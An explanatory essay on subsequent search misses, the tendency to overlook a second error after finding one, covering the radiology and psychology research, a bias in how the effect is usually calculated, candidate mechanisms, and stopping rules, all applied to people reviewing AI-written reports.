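# Subsequent search misses: does finding one error make a reviewer miss the next?

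## What a subsequent search miss is

A subsequent search miss occurs when someone overlooks one thing because they have already found another. Radiologists described the effect in the 1960s, reporting that a doctor who finds one abnormality on an X-ray becomes more likely to overlook another. They named it satisfaction of search, and many still call it that. Cognitive psychologists later produced the same effect in untrained people looking for letters on a screen. It is less clear whether it also happens to people who check long documents.

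Suppose an AI system writes a 30-page report, and a reviewer has to check it before anyone acts on it. Page 3 has a wrong date, which is an obvious flaw, meaning one that is easy to notice. Page 21 gives a dose in milligrams that should be in micrograms. This unit error is a serious flaw, meaning one with large consequences, because it reverses the report's conclusion, so the report recommends the treatment that should be avoided. The reviewer marks the date and reads to the end, but never notices the unit error.

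She might have missed the unit error even if the date had been correct. To test whether finding the wrong date on page 3 makes reviewers less likely to find the unit error on page 21, we need to compare how often they find the unit error in this report and in a copy where page 3 is correct. Suppose 40 reviewers in 100 catch the unit error in that copy, but only 30 in 100 catch it when the wrong date is there too. Then about ten of the 70 misses are subsequent search misses. The other 60 would have happened anyway, and we can't tell from a single miss which group it belongs to. An anecdote about a reviewer who caught a typo and missed a serious error is therefore very weak evidence for the effect.

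### Where the effect and its names come from

The usual citations for the effect are W. J. Tuddenham's 1962 article on visual search and reader error in X-ray diagnosis and M. J. Smith's 1967 book *Error and Variation in Diagnostic Radiology*. Later writers disagree about who named it. Adamo's 2016 dissertation, *Grabbing Your Attention*, cites Tuddenham for the effect and Smith for the name, while Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, credit Tuddenham with the name. According to Adamo, both men thought the effect occurred because a reader who had found one abnormality became satisfied with the meaning of the image and stopped before viewing all of it.

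A doctor looks at a film to explain something, such as a child's sore elbow, and a fracture explains it. Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, writes that the find "satisfies the search for meaning". This is probably the best short explanation of "satisfaction" in the old term, which has little to do with feeling pleased.

The name "satisfaction of search" implies a theory, that readers stop looking once they have found something, but nobody tested it for almost thirty years. *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) noted that no one had yet studied the phenomenon in the laboratory, and compared how well readers detected real lesions in the same images with and without an added, simulated one. A follow-up by the same group found that radiologists spent as long on films with two abnormalities as on films with one. This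 is hard to reconcile with the theory, but the name stayed in use.

Psychologists began studying the effect much later. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, ran ten experiments with untrained searchers and non-medical images, and reported the first demonstration of the effect outside radiology. This made it unlikely that medical training or something peculiar to X-ray films caused the effect. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, review both literatures and conclude that the likely source is a general limit on how people search. Fleck and colleagues were concerned with airports as well as hospitals, since a screener who spots a water bottle in a bag might then miss a box cutter. The wrong date and the unit error have the same structure, although the screener searches an image and a report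 is mostly text.

A group at Duke University that included Stephen Adamo, Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff introduced the newer name in 2013. Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Little Bit of History Repeating* that they wanted a "more theory-neutral term" because the old one did not fit what researchers had learned about the causes. By then, the suspected contributors included time pressure, anxiety and the load that a found target places on working memory, and none looked sufficient on its own.

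Early stopping has since regained some support as an explanation. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, report evidence that it is a substantial cause, at least in their task, and they use the old name throughout. The favored explanation seems to me to have shifted too much to base a name on it, and "subsequent search miss" works whichever explanation is right. Although the term doesn't specify a mechanism, it still requires that the first find caused the later miss.

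### Targets, salience and hit rates

A target is whatever the searcher is looking for, such as a lesion, a letter T, a typo, a bug in a program or a false claim. The report in the example contains two targets, and part of the problem is that the reviewer does not know that. Cain and colleagues contrast a person looking for a pair of shoes on a messy floor, who knows there are two, with radiologists and baggage screeners, who usually do not know how many targets an image holds. Their experiments reproduced this uncertainty by mixing equal numbers of displays with no target, one target and two targets.

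Salience is how easily a target catches the eye. In those displays, every target was a perfect T among shapes that were almost Ts, and its salience was how dark it was. The easy Ts were 57% to 65% black and the hard ones 22% to 45%, and both kinds were equally important.

In a document, the errors that are easiest to notice aren't always the most important. The wrong date is easy to see but may do little harm, while the unit error is hard to see and decides the outcome. An error can also be both easy to notice and important, as when a summary on page 1 gives a small town's population as nine billion. Results from letter displays need to be applied to documents with care, because the letters varied only in how visible they were.

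The hit rate is the share of the targets present that searchers find. Researchers usually compare it between single-target trials, which contain one target, and dual-target trials, which contain two. In an experiment by Hollingworth and colleagues, sixty people recruited online looked for faint, half-transparent faces in photographs of forest and jungle. Some faces were easy to spot because the background looked unlike them, and others were camouflaged by leaves and branches. The hit rate for camouflaged faces was 58.3% when the face was the only one in the scene, and 48.1% when the same face was in the same place but the scene also contained an easy face. That drop of about ten percentage points is the subsequent search miss effect. Adding a camouflaged face did not reduce the hit rate for easy faces, which was 95% either way.

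*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* uses a shorthand that much of the field shares, in which finding target A makes a searcher less likely to report target B than if B had appeared alone. In the AI-written report, A is the wrong date and B is the unit error. A copy containing only the unit error would be a single-target trial, and the copy with both errors is a dual-target trial.

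That translation assumes the effect can occur across a long document. The two faces are in the same photograph, but the date and the unit are eighteen pages apart. There is some reason to think that distance does not rule the effect out. Cain and colleagues cite a radiology study in which it appeared even though the abnormalities were on separate films, presented as belonging to the same patient. They suggest that it operates on the whole case rather than the individual picture. A reviewer may well treat a 30-page report as one case, but she may also treat each section as a fresh start, and we cannot determine which from a study of X-ray films.

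### Other reasons for missing the same error

Reviewers miss errors for many reasons, most of them unrelated to an earlier find. A useful test is to imagine that the date on page 3 had been correct and ask whether the reviewer would have been more likely to catch the unit error.

With an ordinary miss, she would not, because the unit error is hard to see. Hollingworth's participants missed about 42% of the camouflaged faces in scenes with nothing else to find.

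If fatigue made her miss the error on page 21, a clean page 3 would not have helped her either, because she would have been reading for just as long. Krupinski, Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, concluded that fatigue may add to the effect without changing its nature. In their data, the added abnormality made readers report less of everything, including false alarms, whereas fatigue mainly reduced correct detections. The two are easy to confuse in documents, because a reviewer reaches the second error later, when she is likely to be more tired.

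People also miss rare kinds of target, even when no other target is present. Wolfe and colleagues had observers search for a few specific objects and for members of a few broad categories, such as furniture. Observers missed 27% of the category targets when these made up half of all targets, and 37.5% in another experiment where they made up a fifth. If unit errors are rare in the reports a reviewer sees, she may overlook this one for that reason alone.

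Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something unexpected that one isn't looking for. In the best-known medical case, which Wolfe and colleagues recount from their own laboratory, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan. A reviewer checking for errors is looking for mistakes such as wrong units, so missing one is a different kind of miss, unless she was asked to check only the grammar.

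Over-trusting a machine means accepting a result because a machine produced or approved it. A reviewer who assumes that AI systems get their arithmetic right will skip the calculation on page 21 whether or not page 3 has a wrong date. Finding the wrong date could even make her more likely to catch the unit error, because she might read the rest with more suspicion. Adamo and colleagues call a result in that direction an "anti-SSM effect", and it seems plausible enough for AI-written documents that nobody should assume in advance whether finding one error helps or hurts the search for the next.

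### Reaching a verdict and listing every error

Whether a reviewer is wrong to stop after finding one error depends on the purpose of the review. Some reviews are done to decide whether to publish a submission or act on a report, and others to list everything that needs fixing.

A reviewer who only needs a verdict can be right to stop at the first fatal flaw. If she starts with the calculations and finds the unit error, she can reject the report at once, and hunting for a wrong date would waste her time. Someone with forty reports to sort into usable and unusable should probably work this way. Cain and colleagues compare the decision about when to quit to foraging. A person picking berries does best to maximise the rate of finds by moving on when a bush has few berries left. Leaving those berries behind does little harm, but the same policy is bad for a screener looking for bombs.

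The flaw has to be fatal, however. The wrong date is not, so a reviewer who stops there gets the verdict wrong and leaves the list of errors incomplete. In the example's worst outcome, which is quite ordinary, she reports the date, someone corrects it, and the report goes out with a reviewer's approval and the wrong conclusion. Finding an error that isn't real can do the same damage. Hollingworth and colleagues make this point about cancer screening, where the abnormality a radiologist notices first may be a false alarm and the one she then misses may be malignant.

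When a reviewer's job is to list errors, stopping early is a failure even if the first error found is grave, because whoever repairs the report will fix only what is on the list. Medicine often needs both a verdict and a list from the same look at the same images. In one of Taylor's cases, a seven-year-old boy had elbow pain after a fall. The readers identified two subtle fractures but missed a dislocation of the radial head, the top of one of the forearm bones. Their reading was correct as a verdict that the elbow was injured, but incomplete as a guide to treatment.

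The old theory of satisfaction makes most sense if the reviewer confuses these two jobs. Hollingworth and colleagues reason that if the purpose of reading an image is to separate abnormal cases from normal ones, the reader can stop after finding one abnormality. A reviewer told only to "check this report" could likewise take the wrong date as proof that the report has problems and consider her work done. An experimenter who then scored her on the unit error would be testing whether she had listed every error, which nobody had asked her to do.

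Unclear instructions cannot be the whole explanation, though. Hollingworth and colleagues told participants that each scene would contain zero, one or two faces, and asked them to find every face. The easy face still made them miss some of the camouflaged ones.

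## How the effect is measured, and how a faulty calculation can create it

The comparison behind the drop from 58.3% to 48.1% for camouflaged faces includes every dual-target trial, even those on which the searcher never found the easy face. On those trials, finding the easy face can't have caused the searcher to miss the camouflaged one.

Researchers therefore began to leave some dual-target trials out. According to a 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues, early laboratory studies kept only the trials on which the searcher had found the other target at some point, and later ones also required the searcher to have found it first. The second rule biases the result and can produce an effect where none exists, even though it fits the main theories of the effect, which concern how a first find changes the search that follows.

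Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, explain the problem using two targets, A and B. A is the target that searchers may miss after finding B. This reverses the earlier lettering, so A is now the unit error and B is the wrong date. When searchers find A before B, A was usually easy to find on that trial, perhaps because they looked there first or were unusually alert. The dual-target score excludes these successes because it only counts trials on which searchers found B first. The single-target score still includes trials on which A was easy to find, so it comes out higher even if finding B doesn't make searchers more likely to miss A.

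### A worked example

Suppose searchers find A on 65% of single-target trials and B on 90%, and that finding one has no influence on finding the other. These are Becker and colleagues' numbers. In 1,000 dual-target trials we would expect:

- both targets found on 585 (0.65 × 0.90 = 0.585)
- only B found on 315 (0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315)
- only A found on 65
- neither found on 35

Suppose also that searchers find B first in 80% of the 585 trials where they find both. Then they find B before A on 468 trials (585 × 0.80) and A before B on the other 117.

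The usual calculation starts with the 783 trials (468 + 315) on which searchers found B first. They then found A in 468 of these, or 59.8%, about five percentage points below the 65% for A alone. (The paper rounds to 59% and six points.) A researcher with these data would report a subsequent search miss effect, although by construction finding B had no effect.

The whole gap comes from excluding the 117 trials on which searchers found A first. With those trials included, searchers found A on 585 of the 900 trials on which they found B, which is exactly 65%. The older rule gives the same result because it requires only that searchers find B at some point. So when the two finds are independent, the older rule is unbiased, and the refinement introduced the error.

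### The general formula

Becker and colleagues do not try to repair the biased score. They work out what it would be if finding B had no effect, and compare the observed score with that. The expected score is

P(A) × P(B) × s ÷ [P(A) × P(B) × s + P(B) × (1 − P(A))]

where P(A) and P(B) are the single-target hit rates and s is the share of double finds in which B came first. P(B) appears in every term, so it cancels and leaves

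P(A) × s ÷ [P(A) × s + 1 − P(A)].

With 0.65 and 0.80, this gives 0.52 ÷ 0.87, or 59.8% again. The observed score must be below 59.8%, not just below 65%, to show a real effect. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the shorter form to their forest scenes and still found an effect, with an expected score of 55.4% and an observed score of 46.2%.

The size of the bias depends mostly on how often the order of the finds varies. The table shows the score the usual calculation produces when there is no effect.

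| Share of double finds in which B came first | A's true hit rate 90% | A's true hit rate 65% | A's true hit rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 65% | 40% |
| 80% | 88% | 60% | 35% |
| 50% | 82% | 48% | 25% |

If searchers always find B first, there is no bias. If the two targets are equally easy, so that searchers find each one first half of the time, a target with a true hit rate of 65% appears to lose 17 percentage points. Becker and colleagues report that the bias also grows as A gets harder to find. This is true of the bias as a share of A's hit rate. In percentage points, the bias peaks when searchers find A slightly more than half of the time, and shrinks as A gets harder to find than that.

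Researchers can calculate s directly from the dual-target trials, but it is slightly odd to use those trials to predict their own results. Becker and colleagues therefore propose a second estimate, based on single-target search times. For each person, they pair every time taken to find A with every time taken to find B, then calculate the share of pairs in which A took longer. In their data, the two estimates led to much the same result.

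The formula in Adamo and colleagues' review uses hit rates for A and B from dual-target trials, whereas Becker and colleagues take them from single-target trials. If finding B makes people miss A, A's hit rate on dual-target trials is already lower, so the expected score falls along with the observed one. In the extreme case where searchers always find B, the two scores are equal by definition, and the calculation shows no effect however large the real one is. The hit rates should therefore come from single-target trials.

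### What the correction does to real data

Becker and colleagues tried the correction on two experiments they had run for another purpose. Students looked for the letters O and T among 24 items, mostly Qs and misshapen Ls, and pressed a button for each target they found. One experiment had 26 usable participants and the other had 33. The usual calculation gave a statistically significant effect for both letters in both experiments, which most researchers would have taken as a successful replication.

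With the correction, the effect disappeared. The observed scores were close to those expected if finding one letter made no difference to finding the other. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit "no effect" than "some effect", ranged from about 4.5 to 7.4. That is moderately strong evidence for no effect. In a cruder check, the overall hit rate for each letter was also about the same whether or not the other letter was present.

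They then turned to an experiment that Stephen Adamo and three colleagues published in 2019, in which 30 people looked for a dark T and a faint T among Ls. The effect for faint Ts appeared in every calculation, but its size varied a lot. The sizes below are Cohen's d, the average drop divided by how much the drop varies between people. Adamo and colleagues list the same four figures in their review.

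| Trials used for the dual-target score | What it is compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Dark T found at some point | All single-target trials with a faint T | 0.93 |
| Dark T found first | All single-target trials with a faint T | 1.63 |
| Dark T found first | Only the single-target trials with matching layouts | 1.50 |
| Dark T found first | The score expected with no effect | 0.95 |

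The oldest and newest calculations nearly agree, as we would expect from the worked example. When Becker and colleagues estimated the order of finds from single-target search times, the effect size was 0.79. So finding the dark T did make people miss the faint one, but the commonly used calculation made the effect look almost twice as large as it was.

Readers cannot check much of the older laboratory literature for this error, because most published papers report neither the order in which people found the targets nor the full set of single-target search times needed to redo the calculation. Becker and colleagues do not call any particular published effect spurious. Large effects from experiments with one obvious and one faint target are the least likely to be spurious, because people usually find the obvious target first. I would put little weight on a small effect from an experiment with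 two equally visible targets unless the paper applied the correction.

Radiology is less exposed to this problem, because many reader studies counted every case. But Becker and colleagues point to a 1994 study of missed fractures in which the effect was not significant across all cases. It became significant when the researchers kept only the 85% of cases in which readers had reported the added abnormality. Becker and colleagues suspect the same bias here, though the worked example suggests that it need not be present. In that example, searchers found A on 65 trials in 100 whether or not they found B. When the finds are independent like this, dropping the trials where A was missed does not change the rate at which B is missed. Dropping them would create a bias if finding A first made readers stop before they reached B. Either way, an effect that appears in only one of two reasonable analyses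 is weak evidence.

### Matched triplets and their limits

A matched triplet is three versions of one item, identical except that they contain target A, target B or both. For the AI-written report, this adds a copy with only the wrong date to the two copies described earlier. Without this matching, the report with two errors might also be longer or more technical, and reviewers might miss more in it for that reason.

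The 2019 experiment also used triplets to try to correct the bias. The usual calculation drops the dual-target trials on which people found the faint T first, so the analysis dropped the single-target trials with the same layouts too. This was meant to make the remaining single-target and dual-target trials equally hard. It lowered the effect size only from 1.63 to 1.50, and Becker and colleagues tested why.

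If layout determines how hard a target is to find, the layouts that make the faint T easier to find in single-target trials should do the same in dual-target trials. People found the faint T first in about 28% of the dual-target trials. In the matching single-target trials, they found it faster than the dark T in 29% of layouts. If layout alone determined which T was easier to find, these would be the same layouts, and about 29% of all layouts would fall in both groups. If layout played no part, about 8% would fall in both by chance. The observed overlap was 12%, much closer to chance.

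Most of the difficulty therefore came from things that vary between viewings, such as where the person looked first or whether their attention had lapsed, and copying the layout does not reproduce these. The same is probably true of documents, since a reviewer who catches an error on Monday morning could easily miss it in an identical copy on Friday afternoon. Triplets are still worth using, but they don't replace the correction.

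Some researchers still rely on matched images alone to remove the bias, as Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) did in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*. Their participants found 52.2% of single lesions but only 29.6% of second lesions, a gap of 22.6 points. If two lesions are equally hard to find, and people find each of them 52.2% of the time independently, the formula gives a second-lesion score of about 35% even with no effect. By this rough calculation, bias would account for about 17 of the 22.6 points. The true share could be quite different, because the matching removes some of the bias and the lesions were not all equally hard. There may well be a real effect, but the published gap is a poor measure of its size.

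### Other ways to score the same data

Researchers disagreed about how to calculate the effect from hit rates even before the bias was discovered. In *Getting satisfied with “satisfaction of search”*, Biggs (2017) compared four methods on existing data. In his notation, A is the hit rate for a target on its own and a is the hit rate for the same target after another has been found.

- The baseline method is the plain difference, A − a.
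- The weighted method averages the differences for two kinds of target, according to how often each was the second one.
- The adjusted method is the relative loss, (A − a) ÷ A.
- The dependent method multiplies the two single-target hit rates and subtracts a, giving (A × B) − a.

One dataset came from 72 airport security staff and 103 people from a university community, who all searched for Ts among Ls. Both groups showed the effect under the baseline and weighted methods, and the security staff showed a larger effect. The groups did not differ significantly under the adjusted method. The university group showed no significant effect under the dependent method.

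The second dataset came from a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed bags. When a bag held two identical forbidden items, the baseline method showed a loss of 6.5 points for the second item, while the dependent method showed a gain of 4.2 points on the same bags. Whether the first find appeared to hurt or help therefore depended on the method used.

The dependent method is the faulty one because it compares a with A × B. A × B is the chance of finding both targets, whereas a is the chance of finding one when the player has already found the other. Suppose people find one target 80% of the time and another 50% of the time. If the finds are independent, they find both 40% of the time, but someone who has found the first still has a 50% chance of finding the second. Biggs uses this example and mistakenly gives 40% as the expected rate for finding the second after the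 first. The method therefore sets the expected rate too low, most of all when the first target is hard to find. This can make a loss look like a gain, so the method shouldn't be used to argue that a first find helps.

The adjusted method is valid but unstable for hard targets. Players found a blowgun only 13.9% of the time when it was the only target, so a change of 7.6 percentage points became a relative change of 55%. The baseline method is the easiest to interpret, and Biggs recommends it as the default, but it has the bias that Becker and colleagues later described.

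That bias can also distort comparisons between groups. The professionals in Biggs's data found the more visible T first slightly less often than the others did (83% against 86%). If their hit rates were otherwise similar, this alone would make their effect look slightly larger, and the reported difference is in that direction. The single-target score can also create a difference between groups. In *Great expectations*, a 2021 study of how instructions affect search, two groups found both targets about equally often (56% and 53% of dual-target trials) but differed significantly on the subsequent search miss measure. When a study reports only the size of the effect, readers may not be able to tell which of the two scores used to calculate it changed.

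### Missing a target or declining to report it

All of these methods use only hit rates, whereas radiologists usually count false alarms as well. A hit rate can fall because people have become worse at telling a lesion from normal tissue, or because they have become more reluctant to report anything. Researchers need false-alarm counts to distinguish these two causes.

In the earlier example, the wrong date cut the share of reviewers who caught the unit error from 40% to 30%. Suppose that when the date is correct, 10% of reviewers wrongly flag a correct unit elsewhere. If 10% still do so when the date is wrong, the reviewers have become worse at telling correct units from incorrect ones. If only 6% do so, then on the standard model of such judgments they can tell the difference as well as before, but they now need stronger evidence before they flag a unit.

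Radiologists call the first pattern a Type I effect and the second a Type II effect. To tell the two apart, they ask readers to rate their confidence in each report, then plot hits against false alarms at every level of confidence. This plot is called an ROC curve. A Type I effect lowers the curve, while a pure Type II effect moves readers along the same curve, towards fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

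Berbaum and Krupinski report in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* that adding a nodule to chest images did not change how accurately readers detected other abnormalities (P = .93), but did make readers more reluctant to report them (P < .001). When the team reanalyzed its early studies, it found a similar reluctance that it had overlooked, along with a real loss of accuracy. Adamo and colleagues describe the early results as mainly Type I and the later ones as Type II, and nobody has explained the change.

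Laboratory studies with letters mostly report only hit rates, so we usually can't tell which type they found. Counting false alarms doesn't always answer that question either. In the mammogram study, participants clicked on healthy tissue less often when an image held two lesions than when it held one. They may have been more reluctant to click, but they also knew that no image held more than two lesions, so anyone who had found both had no reason to click again.

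A document reviewer who misses a wrong unit may never have noticed it, or she may have noticed something odd and let it pass because she had already marked the report as flawed. Counting only the planted errors she caught would not distinguish these two cases, so an experiment should also count the correct passages she flagged.

### Reviewers of unequal skill

In the worked example, finding A and finding B were independent. Across a group of reviewers they almost never are, because careful reviewers are more likely to find each one. Pooling everyone's results can therefore hide a real effect or even make it appear to reverse.

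Suppose half the reviewers are careful and find each error 80% of the time, while the other half are careless and find each error 20% of the time. When the unit error is the only error, 50% of reviewers find it. Now suppose that finding the wrong date lowers each reviewer's chance of catching the unit error by ten points, to 70% for the careful and 10% for the careless. Out of 100 reviewers, 50 find the wrong date, 40 of them careful and 10 careless. Of these 50, 28 + 1 = 29 also find the unit error. That is 58%, which is eight points higher than the original 50% despite the ten-point drop, because most of the reviewers who found the date are careful ones.

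Becker and colleagues advise computing the expected score separately for each person, which removes this problem when everyone completes dozens or hundreds of trials. It does not correct for variation within a person. Someone who is drowsy on one trial is likely to miss both targets, so finds tend to occur on the same trials, which could hide a small effect. Their null results do not rest only on the assumption that each person performs steadily across trials, because overall hit rates, which do not depend on it, also showed no loss.

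In document review, a person may read only one or two long reports, which is too few to calculate a meaningful score for each individual. It is better to assign reviewers at random to a copy with or without the wrong date and count everyone in each group. In the example above, 45% of reviewers whose copy had the wrong date would catch the unit error, compared with 50% of the others. This gap has the right sign, but it is half the true ten points because only half of the reviewers given the wrong date found it.

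A drawback of this plan is that it measures the effect of the wrong date being there, whether or not anyone found it. Adamo and colleagues point out that an extra target might lower the hit rate for another simply by being present, which they call a "mere presence effect". Someone deciding how to review AI-written reports may not care whether the effect comes from the obvious flaw's presence or its discovery, since either way it makes the serious flaw harder to catch. To attribute the effect to finding the first flaw, a researcher would also need to know what each reviewer found and in what order.

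## Why one find might hide the next: the proposed causes

Radiologists and psychologists have proposed four main ways a first find could cause a later miss. The reviewer might stop too soon (early termination), look for the wrong kind of error (perceptual set) or have too little attention left (resource depletion). The newest proposal, the attentional template theory, is meant to explain the other three through a single process. More than one could operate at once, but they have different implications for whether the reviewer in the example reached the unit error on page 21 and, if she did, what happened there.

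Eye-tracking studies sort misses by where and how long the reader looked. In a scanning error, she never looked at the target. In a recognition error, she looked too briefly to recognize it, and in a decision error, she looked long enough but decided it wasn't a target. *Expectations Influence Visual Search* (Hartzell, 2017) gives about one second as the usual dividing line between recognition and decision errors. On page 21, skipping the dose would be a scanning error, passing over "mg" without taking it in would be a recognition error, and pausing at "mg" but deciding it was probably right would be a decision error.

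### Early termination

The reviewer finds the wrong date, concludes that she has found the report's problem, and stops reading sooner than she otherwise would, so she never reaches the unit error. In the original example she does read to the end, which rules out the strictest version of this account, but she may have skimmed the last ten pages because she thought the job was done.

Early termination should produce scanning errors and shorter searches. People who stop at their first find should finish sooner when there are two targets than when there is one, because finding either target would end the search. Radiologists reported equal search times in the first test of the idea. That counts against early termination but does not refute it, because total time includes the time spent on the first find. A reviewer who spends five minutes correcting the date and still finishes at her usual time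 has spent five minutes less on everything else.

A better measure is how long people keep searching after the first find. In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people who search for less time after a first find miss more second targets, even after allowing for differences in how well they sustain attention. They also suggest that someone who quits early may already have looked at the second target and missed it because her attention was occupied by the first. In that case, stopping early only removed her chance to look again and correct a miss that had another cause.

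### Perceptual set

A reviewer who finds a wrong date on page 3 may start looking for more wrong dates. On page 21, she may then check the year of each citation and miss a wrong dose. This explanation predicts extra misses mainly among errors unlike the first. She should be at least as likely to catch another wrong date on page 21 as if page 3 had contained no errors.

Perceptual set cannot explain cases in which finding one target makes a searcher miss an identical one. Adamo and colleagues report that this happens in simulated baggage searches, although less often than with dissimilar targets. But the usual calculation greatly exaggerates the effect for targets that are equally easy to find, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

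Similarity is also hard to define for errors in a document. The baggage experiments counted two items as similar if they had the same color or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. A wrong year and a wrong unit might seem similar because both are small errors involving numbers, but a reviewer needs to know about the dates to catch the first and about the drug to catch the second.

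### Resource depletion

Finding a target takes up attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. If the first find is still using that capacity, less remains for recognizing the next target. The reviewer reads the dose on page 21 while still partly thinking about the date, perhaps wondering whether it affects the report's timeline.

The most direct support for the theory would be if people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared as soon as they found it, and Adamo and colleagues cite laboratory results of this kind. An equal number of misses would count against the theory. They also point out that the theory doesn't explain why a target should keep using resources after someone has found it.

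Timing makes this account hard to apply to documents. Part of its support comes from the attentional blink, a lapse in which people miss a second target that appears about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. At two minutes a page, the reviewer reaches page 21 more than half an hour after finding the date. That is too long for an attentional blink, but the reviewer might still be worrying about the timeline. If that worry causes the miss, writing it down and settling it before reading on should help.

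Recognition errors fit resource depletion well, and they are evidence against early termination because the searcher did look at the target. Scanning errors are harder to interpret. Adamo and colleagues point out that memory load may narrow the area a person takes in at each glance, so that they never look at a target off to one side. Perceptual set could have the same result if an unfamiliar-looking target fails to attract attention. Eye tracking could therefore show that the reviewer never looked at the dose, but not why.

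### The attentional template theory

A template, in this literature, is a mental representation of what one is looking for, which steers attention towards things that resemble it. People can keep a familiar template in long-term memory, where it takes up little capacity. Adamo and colleagues propose that finding a target brings the template back into working memory in the form of that particular target. They build the theory on three tenets:

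- The first target becomes the template, so people find similar second targets more easily than dissimilar ones. The more closely the two targets match, the smaller the subsequent search miss effect should be.
- The more attention and working memory the template takes up, the more second targets people miss.
- The first target loses its priority over time. Misses should become less common as the search continues, and dissimilar targets should become as easy to find as similar ones.

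Under the first two tenets, perceptual set and resource depletion have a shared cause. The third changes how to interpret the evidence for early termination. People who search for longer would miss less not only because they cover more of the display, but also because the template has faded. It would be evidence against the theory if people missed similar and dissimilar targets equally often soon after a find, or if the difference in miss rates never disappeared.

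Its proposers called the theory "largely untested" in 2021, and the evidence since is mixed. In the virtual mammogram study by Adamo and colleagues, novices found 36.7% of second lesions of the same type as the first, but 18.9% of those of the other type. Experienced readers found about 29% of each. Both groups were quicker to find a second lesion of the same type, which suggests that the first lesion guided the experienced readers' search too. Experienced readers may have switched templates sooner because they know that the two types of lesion, masses and calcifications, can occur together.

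*The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors* (Adamo and Schmidt, 2024) reports three behavioral experiments and one that recorded brain activity. People missed more second targets when these differed from the first, but this effect appeared in searches lasting a second or less. That timing fits the third tenet, but it also makes the theory a poor explanation for a miss on page 21, since the date should have lost its priority before the reviewer turned the page. Something would have to restore that priority, such as the same wrong date recurring on page 20 or her own comment about it staying visible in the margin.

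### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Changing the example report would distinguish the proposed causes better than asking the reviewer why she missed the error. The table gives the expected change in the subsequent search miss effect.

| Change to the report | Early termination | Perceptual set | Resource depletion | Attentional template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error on page 21 is another wrong date | No change | Smaller | No change | Smaller |
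| The first wrong date vanishes once she marks it | No change | No change | Smaller | Smaller |
| The unit error comes just after the first wrong date | Smaller | No clear prediction | Larger | Larger |

The last row matters most for long documents. Rereading the paragraph could help if an obvious flaw mainly hides errors in the next line or two, but not if it changes how carefully the reviewer reads the remaining 27 pages. The effects of early termination and perceptual set could plausibly last that long, because a belief that the job is done, or that the problem is dates, lasts longer than a second.

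### Stopping as a choice

Stopping early isn't necessarily a mistake, because reviewers have limited time. A reviewer should search for another minute if the expected benefit is greater than the value of using that minute for something else. The expected benefit is the chance that an error remains, multiplied by the chance of finding it in that minute and the harm that missing it would cause.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the reviewer has a 2% chance of finding it in each minute of checking. Missing it would add ten hours of work later. The next minute of checking then saves an expected 0.30 × 0.02 × 600 = 3.6 minutes of later work, so she should go on. Each minute without a find makes a serious flaw less likely. After about 77 minutes without one, the chance is down to roughly 8% and another minute of checking saves only about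 one minute, so she should stop.

*A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) gives a general version of this rule and relates it to fishing, proofreading, software testing and foraging. A searcher stops when the expected number of fish left, multiplied by their average value and the rate of catching them, falls to the value of the time spent. Finding the wrong date could change any of these quantities. If the reviewer expects someone to send the report back and check it again from scratch, missing the unit error now does less harm, and stopping becomes more reasonable. If the harm from a missed error falls on others, she may stop too soon for them while acting sensibly for herself.

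Detection rates also differ between errors, and a reviewer can easily misjudge them. She may catch nearly every wrong date but miss many wrong units. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, shows that treating all misprints as equally easy to find underestimates how many remain, because the ones left over are mostly the hard ones. In his most extreme case, the detection rate averages 90% per reading, and after four readings 22 times as many misprints remain as a model with equal detection rates predicts. (The paper gives the standard deviation of the detection rates as 0.05, but its listed parameters imply about 0.10. If it were 0.05, about three times as many would remain as predicted.)

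Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies similar reasoning to checking AI drafts. In one of his examples, a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours, or 600 minutes. If a full check catches every error, it is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. His model also implies that trusting a draft too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If an existing error takes five minutes on average to find, and errors are common enough to justify checking, underestimating the error rate tenfold wastes about 33 minutes per draft, while overestimating it tenfold wastes about seven.

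Lijo tested part of this on an AI model reviewing short financial briefs. When he told it the true error rate, it usually checked nothing at 2% and always checked everything at 10% or more. When he told it that 3% of drafts had an error but the true rate was 30%, it made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when he told it the true rate. Lijo cautions that the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

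His model assumes that each draft contains at most one error that matters, so a reviewer who finds it should stop looking. Our reviewer would likewise stop after finding the wrong date if she believed it was the only thing wrong with the report.

### When a find is evidence of more errors

In practice, a wrong date may be a reason to expect other errors. Whoever or whatever produced it may have been careless elsewhere. Suppose that 30% of documents have a serious flaw, and that an obvious flaw appears in 60% of those and in 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 documents:

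- 300 have a serious flaw, and 180 of these also have an obvious one
- 700 have no serious flaw, and 140 of these have an obvious one

An obvious flaw therefore appears in 320 documents, of which 180, or 56%, also have a serious one. Finding the wrong date should raise the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to 56%, so she should search longer. With the figures used for the stopping rule, she should give up after about 131 minutes without success, instead of 77. If she finds no obvious flaw, the chance of a serious one falls to 120 in 680, or 18%.

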